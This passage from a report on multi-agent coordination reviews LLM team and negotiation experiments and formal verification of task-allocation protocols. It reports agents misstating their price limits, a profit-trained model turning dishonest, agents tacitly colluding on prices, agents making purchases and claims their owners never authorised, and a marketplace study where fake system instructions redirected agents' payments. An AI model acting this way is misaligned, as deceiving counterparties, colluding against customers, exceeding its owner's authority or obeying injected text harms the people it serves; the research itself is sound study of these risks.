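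One of the records shows how a team can lose a requirement that everyone could read. The agents were building a file-transfer tool, and a reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers. In the next review, the reviewer accepted those tests, which were correct, even though nobody had done the work it had requested.

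### Whether stronger models remove these failures

Nobody seems to have done a count like Cemri and colleagues' for the strongest models of late 2026, and the models in the DPBench test are several generations old. Agent teams can clearly do harder work now. Google (2026) reports that its teams solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

Anthropic compared model generations by having teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, and the team had to merge them. With 80 agents, teams using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to files it had written. Only teams using Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.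 All the games were bad, even when teams merged most of their changes. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference.

A second test is closer to the problem of an operator's missing knowledge. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. After discussion, groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In the two-robot example, the equivalent is A alone learning that the ground at −5 is unsafe. A has to realize that the others need to know, and the others have to give A's report more weight than the plan they already share.

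These results support a limited version of the claim. The strongest model mostly avoided this failure, but several other capable models still showed it. In the game experiment, changing the model generation sometimes led to isolation instead of conflict. Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence doesn't produce coordination by itself.

### What a fixed algorithm guarantees

The bundle algorithm is guaranteed to reach a conflict-free allocation within a known number of rounds if messages arrive and its other conditions hold. Experiments can't establish such a guarantee for agents that negotiate by conversation, because a team that avoids deadlock in 20 episodes may still deadlock in the next one. A new model or a reworded instruction can also change how often the team deadlocks.

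The algorithm, however, needs a list of tasks and a score for each, and a language model may be the only practical source of both. A developer could have the agents estimate the scores and let the algorithm assign the tasks. But the convergence proof requires an agent to calculate the same score whenever it is in the same situation, and a language model may not, so the software would have to store each estimate and reuse it. If the scores didn't have diminishing marginal gain, they would still need bid warping. Even then, the proof would guarantee only that the agents agree on an assignment, because an agent with a confident but wrong estimate would win tasks just as one with a faulty sensor does.

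Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents divides work more simply. Language models decide what the tasks are, and a database records who has claimed them. The database can prevent two agents from claiming the same entry, but not from claiming two entries that describe the same work in different words. A robot that has lost contact with the database can't claim anything.

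## Language-model agents bargaining for different owners

Language-model agents with different owners each try to get a good deal for their own side, and one owner's gain can be another's loss. In most experiments on this, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of goods.

Paying another robot to take over a task has the same form as a sale, with the owner who pays as the buyer and the owner who is paid as the seller. In the running example, A's owner would pay up to 8 to have robot B take the task at 4, and B's owner would accept no less than 5. The difference of 3 is the surplus, the joint gain from the deal, and the price determines how the owners share it. Findings about how agents haggle, mislead each other about their limits or agree to prices outside those limits should therefore apply to tasks too.

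Tasks also differ from goods. A shop pays the same for a phone whatever else it sells that day, but a robot's marginal cost depends on the tasks it already holds. A buyer can look up the retail price of a phone, but driving to 4 has no published price. A robot that agrees to a task still has to do it, and these experiments don't test whether agents finish the work they take on.

### Gains that people leave unclaimed

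Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents bargaining for real owners. In interviews of under ten minutes, 69 Anthropic employees told a Claude model what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. In a later survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service. The median price across all runs of the market was $12, so many people wouldn't bother to negotiate such deals themselves.

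Companies have a similar reason to delegate, because negotiating with every small supplier costs more than it saves. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to measure how much of the possible joint profit agents capture. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational negotiators.

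Neither study compared the agents with people negotiating the same deals. Liang and Xu cite Kirshner and colleagues, who found that agents were more inclined than people to reach agreement. This raised the total gain but could make the shares less equal. A profitable deal always existed in the simulations, so they avoided the difficulty behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

Agents do less well when gains depend on trading concessions. For example, if A's owner mainly wants an early start and B's owner mainly wants quick payment, both gain if B starts early and A pays at once. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents often work out the other side's preferences early and accurately but don't reliably use them to make such trades. A template for proposing exchanges made the offers clearer but no more effective.

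### Deals that lose money

An agent that closes nearly every deal may also close some it should refuse. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property, each playing both buyer and seller against every other model. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget, which ranged from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. The researchers told the buyer not to exceed its budget and the seller not to sell below cost. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both instructions, so the agents should have walked away.

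These are the rates at which each model broke its limit:

| Model | Exceeded the budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Often the seller had asked about the budget, and the buyer had disclosed it despite an instruction to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then based its price on the budget. Large budgets also made buyers bargain less, and the average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Other buyers kept asking for reductions after the seller had named its final price, until the limit of 30 rounds ended the negotiation.

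These models are now old, and Liang and Xu found that newer ones make far fewer such errors. They counted the deals in which one side accepted terms it should have expected to lose money on, despite instructions to refuse them. The rate was 19.2% for the weakest model from each company, 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the most capable. When the most capable models from different companies faced each other, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money.

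GPT-4o-mini had the best record on budgets in Zhu and colleagues' test but the worst results in Liang and Xu's, where 36.2% of its deals lost money for one side. This is probably because a buyer with a budget only has to compare two numbers, while Liang and Xu's buyers had to estimate their revenue under uncertain demand. Bargaining over tasks is closer to the second case, because a robot must work out a new route before it knows how much travel a task would add. Ordinary software can do that calculation and reject a deal that doesn't make up for the added travel. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models, and a robot that has lost contact may have only a small model on board.

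### Who gets the larger share

A deal can be profitable for both owners and still favour the one with the better agent. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of models on 39 negotiations that every pair had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, buyers using weaker models paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, sellers using weaker models received 7–14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did as the seller. The sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage than the price because their wholesale cost stayed the same.

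Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games with up to ten agents. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or chose projects for a shared budget. More capable agents increased the joint gain but also took more from weaker ones. Suppose two weak agents find a division worth 10 and take 5 each. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, it might find a division worth 14 and take 10, leaving the other owner with 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, play changes from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably improve their bargaining. Differences in capability mattered less in the treaty game than in the other two.

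Of these games, dividing items is the most similar to dividing tasks. The main difference is that agents try to get items but avoid tasks, so a strong agent would presumably leave its weaker partner with the more demanding tasks.

A more capable model doesn't always get a larger share of the surplus. In Liang and Xu's tests, GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, but the pattern was different between companies. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the leading OpenAI and Google models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise found that leading models keep distinct bargaining styles instead of converging on one rational strategy.

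Owners can also influence the split through the prompt. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor δ, which sets how much a deal loses in value with each further round:

value of a deal in round t = profit × δ^(t − 1)

A deal in round three keeps 81% of its value for an agent with a δ of 0.9 but only 16% for one with a δ of 0.4, so the agent with the lower δ has more reason to give way. Buyers received 70.9% of the surplus when they had 0.9 and sellers had 0.4, and 40.2% when these values were reversed. In theory, the buyers' shares should have been about 91% and 13%, so the results shifted in the predicted direction but stayed closer to an even split.

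Liang and Xu's experimental factors explained only 15% of the variation in shares. Patience accounted for 90% of that 15%, or about 14% of all the variation. Each agent also knew the other's discount factor, which real owners would probably keep private.

An owner can give its agent a false figure for the owner's patience. When the owner lost little by waiting, five of the nine models did better as buyers if the prompt made them less patient than the owner was. As sellers, all nine did best on average with the true figure. Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when both owners adjust the figure strategically.

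Asking an agent to bargain hard had less effect in Project Deal. Sellers who asked their agents to be aggressive received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers who asked for the same didn't pay significantly less.

The model each agent used mattered more. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, and in two of them each person was equally likely to get the then-leading Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus received $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People exchanged goods in only one market, where every agent used Opus, so the comparison between models rests mainly on simulated sales of real belongings.

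### False statements and belief in them

Agents can improve their share by misstating their limits. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested how often they try this and whether it works. A buyer and a seller bargained over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Depending on the game, both, one or neither knew the other's limit. Five models each played 320 games against copies of themselves.

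A language model that knew both limits then rated honesty and credulity in the conversations from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 meant an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 1 meant a misleading but technically true claim, and 2 meant withholding information without misleading. A credulity score of 2 meant weighing claims critically, and 3 meant tending to trust them. When only one agent knew both limits, its honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role, and the other agent's credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69. These averages suggest that misleading claims were common and that the listeners were slightly too trusting, but they don't show what share of statements were false.

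In one game, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread wrote that it couldn't go below $2.30, and the buyer paid $2.30. An agent negotiating over tasks could overstate the cost of a trip in the same way.

The deception brought no overall benefit. The uninformed side received more of the surplus, although economic theory predicts that the better-informed side will capture most of it. Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit received 58–70% of the surplus, and sellers who didn't know the buyer's limit received 62–68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices and the informed ones made concessions towards those prices.

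This changed when the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its own share of the surplus as the only goal. As a seller facing an uninformed buyer, it raised prices by 35–47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44–0.72. With one method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. The trained sellers also closed fewer deals. Nobody had rewarded the model for lying, so an owner who trains an agent purely on profit may unintentionally produce a dishonest negotiator.

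### Markets with many agents

An agent in a larger market must also choose whom to deal with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. Each customer wanted certain dishes or services and certain extras, such as parking, and an order missing even one of them was worth nothing. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, ask them questions, compare offers and pay.

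Asking questions helped the leading models, which generally did better for their customers than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu without checking the extras. When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

The models made worse choices when a search returned more results. When the number of results rose from three to a hundred, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

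They also tended to accept the first offer that arrived. Depending on the model and market, agents chose the first of three proposals 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. A fleet could therefore win tasks by answering first instead of doing the work cheaply. Software could hold all the bids until a deadline, like the one in a Contract Net announcement, and then show them together. This might help, because the leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of a search list.

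Businesses also tried to manipulate the agents, some by advertising false awards and invented reviews, and others by including text disguised as system instructions to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

A bid that consists only of numbers can't contain such text. Restricting agents to these bids may also reduce joint profit only slightly. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the agents captured 92.8% of the possible joint profit, compared with 95.4% when they could talk. But the restriction works only if numbers can describe the whole deal, as they could in that experiment.

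### High prices without an agreement

If several fleets bid for a customer's tasks, competition should push their bids down towards their costs. In tacit collusion, the bids stay higher even though the fleets have never agreed to keep them there, and the fleets gain at the customer's expense.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the experiment that later studies build on. Two agents set prices for competing firms, with instructions to maximize long-term profit. After each period, each agent received both prices and its own sales figures. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and they weren't given a formula for demand or told that their rival was a program. They soon settled on prices well above the competitive level.

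Small changes in the prompt's wording affected the agents' profits. One prompt repeated the goal of long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's and led the agents to write more about avoiding price wars.

To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that the agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, which resembles punishment. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2 and in auctions, which fleets would use to compete for tasks.

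In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their agents priced competitively when instructed to care only about immediate profit, so the higher prices were not simply a failure to find the competitive price. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) makes a similar argument about markets in which firms choose how much to produce, where prices averaged 12–32% above the competitive level. But a high price can also be a mistake. In a later experiment, GPT-5 nano agents drifted above the monopoly price and lost profit as a result.

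A stronger doubt is whether collusion survives when sellers differ, as they would in a real market. Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents based on the DeepSeek-R1 model:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
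| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Different aims, unequal data and a fourth or fifth seller all weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) then tested four sellers with inexpensive models from four companies. Lee measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. Markets with only Claude agents covered 79% of that distance, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets covered none of it because the GPT agents set their prices too high.

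Mixing the models didn't significantly reduce collusion on average, although a market with one agent from each company was less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of their members. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and its rivals profited by charging slightly less. A customer therefore can't rely on variety among the sellers' models to prevent collusion, and the seller that raises the price may not benefit most.

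Optimizing agents' prompts can make collusion more stable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that ordinary agents' prices were unstable and looked collusive only on average. Agents with automatically optimized prompts held their prices steady, even in new markets.

Fleets bidding for tasks would find some of this harder. In the pricing experiments, the same sellers met for hundreds of periods and their costs never changed. A robot's cost changes with its position, so a low bid may come from a robot that is simply nearby, and rivals can't easily tell whether to retaliate. On the other hand, open bids in a sequential auction show bidders what they need to follow and punish each other, while sealed bids would show them less.

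### What an absent owner cannot notice

An owner can check afterwards whether an agent stayed within its price limit, but it is much harder to spot a poor deal within that limit. In Project Deal, participants rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic could measure the disadvantage of having Haiku only because it had run the same market several times.

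A robot's owner sees only one result. If B's owner receives 5.50 for the trip to 4, which costs 5, the owner makes a profit but can't tell from the record that A's owner would have paid almost 8.

An agent explaining its bid might reveal that its battery is low, that its owner has no other work or that a customer is waiting. This may not affect the current price, but the other owner can use it in the next negotiation. The agent's own owner would have to read the messages to find out what it had revealed. The experiments on honesty don't measure this harm because those agents had no memory of earlier games.

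Collusion can look like success to the agent's owner, who sees healthy profits but may still be liable. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Agents can also make commitments that their owners never authorized. In Project Deal, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a story about having just moved house. Neither did much harm, but a task agent could just as easily promise that robot B will reach 4 by noon when its owner has already promised B to someone else. Checking the price wouldn't catch the problem, since the price might be excellent. A's owner may then turn down other offers and find out only at noon that no robot is coming.

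## Proving a negotiation protocol correct before deployment

A test shows how a protocol behaved in one run. But messages can arrive in many orders, and an operator who will be out of contact needs to know how the protocol handles the untested ones too. Formal verification uses mathematics or exhaustive search to establish how a protocol behaves in every case a model of it allows.

### Stating what must hold

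A program can check only precise requirements. Four of them cover much of what can go wrong when agents divide work:

| Requirement | Type | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| No two agents hold the same task | Safety | A moment when A and B both hold it |
| No group of agents waits on itself | Safety | A moment when each member is waiting for another member to act |
| Every announced task eventually has an agent | Liveness | A run that stops, or goes on forever, without one |
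| The negotiation ends | Liveness | A run that goes on forever |

A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. A log can show that a team broke a safety property, but not that it broke a liveness property while the team is still running, because the good event may still come. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "every task has an agent within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since a log can show that 60 seconds passed and a task still had no agent.

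A protocol needs both types. Agents that never claim anything will never hold the same task twice, but they also do no work.

Temporal logic expresses such requirements as formulas. G means "always" and F means "eventually". The usual symbols stand for not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and "if … then" (→). For robots A and B and a task t:

G ¬(holds(A, t) ∧ holds(B, t))

At no point in any run do A and B both hold task t.

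G (announced(t) → F (holds(A, t) ∨ holds(B, t)))

Whenever the manager announces task t, A or B holds it then or later.

To write the formula, the designer must decide what "holds" means. In the three-robot example of the bundle algorithm, all the robots claimed the task at 4 before their first exchange. That breaks the first formula, although nothing had gone wrong. The designer could replace "holds" with "has started", or put F in front of the formula so that it requires only that double claims eventually stop for good.

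### Model checking a small Contract Net

A model checker is a program that works through every state a model can reach. Suppose a manager wants to give out the task at 4. Robot A, at 0, will bid 4, and robot B, at 9, will bid 5. The radio may lose one message. The check goes as follows:

1. The designer lists the states of each agent. The manager is ready, is waiting for bids, has awarded the task to A, or has awarded it to B. Each bidder is idle, waiting for an award, or working.
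2. The designer does the same for the radio. Each link to a bidder is empty or carries an announcement or an award. Each link back is empty or carries a bid. One more variable records whether the radio has already lost a message.
3. The designer lists the events that change these states, such as sending, receiving or losing a message. At the deadline, the manager awards the task to the lowest bidder it has heard from.
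4. The checker starts from the initial state and finds every state that one event can lead to. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more.
5. The checker tests safety properties in every state. For liveness properties, it looks for runs that stop, or repeat forever, before the good event happens.

These variables have 4 × 3² × 3² × 2² × 2 = 2,592 combinations of values, many of which no run can reach. The manager sends only one award, so A and B never both hold the task. But the checker finds a run that breaks the liveness formula:

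| Event | Manager | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ready | Idle | Idle |
| The manager announces the task | Waiting for bids | Idle | Idle |
| A receives the announcement and bids 4 | Waiting for bids | Waiting for award | Idle |
| B receives the announcement and bids 5 | Waiting for bids | Waiting for award | Waiting for award |
| The deadline passes and the manager sends A the award | Awarded to A | Waiting for award | Waiting for award |
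| The radio loses the award | Awarded to A | Waiting for award | Waiting for award |

Nothing more can happen. The manager has recorded A as the winner, but nobody goes to 4. A run like this, which shows how a property fails, is called a counterexample.

The designer can now change the protocol and run the checker again. If the manager gives the task to B when A doesn't acknowledge the award, a lost acknowledgement can again lead both robots to do the task. If the manager instead keeps sending the award to A until A acknowledges it, the protocol works when the radio loses only one message. If the radio can lose any number of messages, the checker finds a run in which every copy of the award is lost.

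The designer can rule out that run by adding a fairness assumption, which is that a message the manager keeps sending eventually arrives. The proof then gives no limit on how long delivery takes, and it doesn't apply to a robot that stays out of range.

Adding a third bidder raises the number of combinations from 2,592 to 58,320. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main practical limit on model checking.

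### What checks of the Contract Net have found

The Contract Net can leave a task undone even when every message arrives. *Debugging Agent Interactions* (Flater, 2000) describes a factory simulation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which a manager offered three jobs to three machines at the same time. The machines had enough capacity for all the jobs, but one job usually went unassigned.

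The software logged that machines had refused jobs but not why, so Flater changed it to record the reasons. A machine that bid on a job reserved time for it. Until it received the result, it refused any other job that needed the same time, even though it might lose the first one.

Flater then modelled a simpler version with a cheap machine that had time for one job and a fast machine that had time for two. The model had about 2,732 states and allowed 66 different sequences of awards and failures. In 36 of those sequences, the machines competed for one job and both refused another, so nobody did it. Flater expected this outcome to be even more common in practice, because announcements usually arrive close together.

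The model made it possible to test several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A machine delays its reply while its schedule is provisionally full | The negotiation can deadlock |
| The manager offers one job at a time | Every job gets done, but negotiation takes longer |
| The manager offers a refused job again later | Every job gets done, because the fast machine can start late and still finish on time |
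| Bids aren't binding, and the winner confirms or declines the award | Every job gets done |

Delaying replies can leave every agent waiting forever, although it had looked like a sound general solution. Suppose the cheap machine has bid on job 1 and the fast machine on jobs 2 and 3. The manager waits for both machines' replies before it awards any job, and each machine waits for an answer to its bids before it replies about the other jobs, so none of them can proceed. Letting winners decline worked best, but Smith had left that option out of the original protocol to save messages.

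Other checks found no faults, but their results depended on what counted as success. *Modelling and Analysing the Contract Net Protocol* (Billington, Gupta and Gallasch, 2008) studied a version in which bidders can improve provisional bids before the manager confirms one. It found no deadlocks, and the manager and bidders always finished with the same view of who had the contract. However, the acceptable endings included the manager rejecting every bid, which leaves the task unassigned. The manager can also keep making and withdrawing provisional awards, so the negotiation is certain to end only under a fairness assumption.

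Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, checked a Contract Net with one manager and two bidders. They report verifying that whenever the manager announces the task, some bidder eventually receives the award. But the program printed in the paper lets a bidder refuse a task that is too heavy for it. If both refuse, nobody receives the award, and the paper doesn't explain how the property could still hold.

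*Verifying the Contract Net Protocol* (Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, 2004) points out that an earlier diagram of the protocol deadlocks if every contractor refuses. In the paper's own version, the negotiation ends normally when this happens. The paper proves by hand that the negotiation always ends, for any number of contractors, and that the manager and each contractor then agree on whether the contractor did the work. The proof assumes that agents are sincere, trust one another and always reply.

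### The Alloy analysis of consensus-based auctions

Consensus-based auctions have more states to check than a Contract Net because every agent keeps its own record of winners, bids and timestamps. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* examines them with the modelling language Alloy. Alloy's analyser turns the model and the property being checked into one logical formula, and a solver searches for counterexamples up to a size that the user sets.

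The agents in the model are computers that bid to host parts of a virtual network, but they follow the same auction rules that drones would use. The model includes the network links, the messages in transit and the rules for resolving conflicting records. The study varied two bidding policies: whether an agent's score for an item can rise as it claims other items, and whether an agent that loses an item also releases the items it claimed after that one.

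| | Agents keep later items | Agents release later items |
|---|---|---|
| Scores never rise | Agreement | Agreement |
| Scores can rise | Agreement | Bids can cycle forever |

This result is consistent with the bundle algorithm's convergence proof, because the algorithm releases later items and the proof requires that scores never rise. Neither policy causes the problem alone, so a designer who tested them one at a time might miss it.

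The search covered only three agents and two items, so it would miss any cycle that needs three items. The first version of the model produced about 259,000 logical clauses, and the check took about a day. Simpler ways of representing numbers and relations cut this to 190,000 clauses and less than two hours.

The property was also weak. In the paper's simplified listing, the check passes if all the agents' records match at one moment, even if they differ again later. It would also pass if the matching records showed no winner for any item.

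In the rebidding attack mentioned earlier, an agent keeps bidding on items it has lost. The study suggests that agents counter this by signing their messages and remembering their neighbours' bids, so that they can ignore forbidden bids.

### Larger teams and robots that fail

Checking a protocol with three agents does not show whether it works with four. Parameterized model checking covers every team size at once, but only for some kinds of protocol. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (2026) applies it to algorithms in which an agent acts once it has received enough messages of a certain kind.

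The study splits one agreement algorithm into three layers. It checks the lowest layer, replaces that layer with a simpler description of its behaviour, then checks the layer above. Models in which agents work in synchronized rounds were much quicker to check than models without a common clock. The method doesn't apply directly to consensus-based auctions, where agents compare the sizes of bids instead of counting messages.

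Verification tools can also produce the allocation. *SMT-Based Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) describes a planner that writes the requirements as constraints and uses a solver to find a plan that meets them. Two robots can't start the same task, because one variable would then need two different values. This guarantee covers the plan but not what the robots do if they lose contact while carrying it out.

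Robots that may break down need guarantees based on probability. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty*, Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues (2018) describe each robot's possible actions and the probability of each outcome, and write the tasks and safety rules in temporal logic. Their method plans in advance how to reassign tasks if a robot fails, and calculates probabilistic guarantees for the team's performance and safety. These guarantees are only as accurate as the failure rates the designer supplies.

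### Machine-checked proofs of auctions

A model checker can't list every possible set of bids in an auction if prices can take any value. Researchers can instead write a mathematical proof in a formal language, so that a program called a proof assistant can check it line by line.

In *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013) used a proof assistant to check an auction with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments described earlier. They proved that any valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome, that no item goes to two bidders, and that no bidder's payment is negative. They wrote some definitions twice, once in textbook style for auction experts and once as an algorithm, and proved that both give the same result. The proof assistant then generated a working program from the algorithm, which removed the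 risk of errors from coding it by hand.

Proving a protocol correct doesn't show that honest bidding is in a bidder's interest, as *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) points out. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that a program took a quarter of a second to verify that a Vickrey auction is strategy-proof, meaning that no bidder can gain by bidding dishonestly, for any number of bidders. Researchers first had to prove by hand that the simplified model the program checked represented the real auction.

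Language models have since made such proofs much cheaper to write. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library in which language models translate economics and computing papers into Lean, which checks the proofs. By July 2026 the library held 20 complete papers, including work on auctions, in nearly a million lines of code. Translating one paper used about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription.

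Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the researcher intended. Garg finds that most errors occur in translating the intended claim into a formal statement. Each paper therefore has a short file containing only its definitions and theorems, so that people can check them without reading the proofs.

Readers also need to know which steps the proof assistant didn't check. In *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026), a study of advertising auctions, Lean checked every theorem in the main analysis. But the paper cites earlier work for the claim that the optimization method behind one of its algorithms converges, so the guarantee that this algorithm will reach an answer depends on a step Lean didn't check.

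### What a group can achieve whatever the others do

The temporal formulas above describe what happens in every run, so they can't express whether some of the agents could get the work done if the rest refused to help. Alternating-time temporal logic adds an operator for this. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ means that the agents in group C have strategies that make φ true whatever the other agents do. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) gives the example of a bridge game in which West and East can together guarantee a win.

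For robots A, B and C and the tasks at 4 and −5, a designer could check:

⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (done(4) ∧ done(−5))

A designer can check a formula stating that robots A and B have a way to get both tasks done, whatever robot C does. Suppose C has a broken motor and bids 0 for everything. If the protocol forbids A and B from doing a task that C has won, the formula is false, because C can win both tasks and never move. If A and B may take over any task that C hasn't finished by a deadline, the formula can be true. By checking the formula, the designer can find out before deployment whether one bad robot can block the team.

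*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) explains that ATL treats every agent outside the group as an opponent. This assumption suits faulty robots and robots with other owners, but it is too pessimistic about a teammate that would normally help.

The basic logic can also overestimate what agents can do, because it lets them base their choices on facts they can't observe. Suppose A has enough battery for one trip, and a casualty lies at either 4 or −5. In either case some trip reaches the casualty, so under the basic logic A is able to reach it. But A doesn't know which trip to make. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) uses a stricter version, in which a strategy must work in every situation that the agents consider possible. The stricter version is the relevant one for robots that have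 lost contact with one another.

A team may also have to work efficiently over a long period, a requirement the original logic can't express. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds long-run averages to the logic, so a designer could ask whether two robots have a single strategy that answers every request and keeps their average energy use below a limit.

### What a proof leaves open

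The studies of negotiation protocols above rest on these assumptions:

| Study | Agents | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flater | One manager, two machines | Arrive instantly |
| Paurobally and colleagues | One manager, any number of contractors | Always arrive |
| Wooldridge and colleagues | One manager, two bidders | Always arrive |
| Billington and colleagues | One manager, one to five bidders | Always arrive, in any order |
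| Alloy study | Three agents, two items | Wait in a buffer, with no losses described |

None of these proofs covers the run in which the radio lost A's award. Boukredera, Maamri and Aknine (2013) warn in *Modeling and Analysis of Reliable Contract Net Protocol* that the basic protocol has serious drawbacks where timing and fault tolerance matter. An operator whose robots have poor radio links should therefore check which message losses a proof allows for before considering what it proves.

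Checking a protocol with only a few agents can miss errors in rules that apply only to larger groups. In the model that Billington and colleagues built, the manager can provisionally reject the remaining bids after choosing a new favourite, but this step can occur only with three or more bidders. A check with two would have passed even if the step had been wrong. They conjecture that their results hold for any number of bidders, but checking larger numbers takes much more computation. The number of states rose from 15 with one bidder to 63,542 with five, and the analysis took 18 seconds for four bidders and more than 21 minutes for five.

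A proof about a model also doesn't cover mistakes in the program the robots run. Generating the program from the proof narrows this gap, but the program still depends on clocks, sensors and radios that the proof assumes work correctly. Starling's software sent commands at the wrong times even when its plans met every limit, and a proof about the plans would not have revealed the timing errors. CADRE's developers tested their software on the flight rovers for a similar reason.

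The requirements may also leave out something the operator cares about. If A goes to 4 and B to −5, the robots travel 18 instead of 10 yet satisfy all four requirements in the first table. The designer could add a limit on the total distance, but a checker would calculate that distance with the designer's own cost formula. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* derives margins that help when costs are inaccurate, but not when the formula leaves something out.

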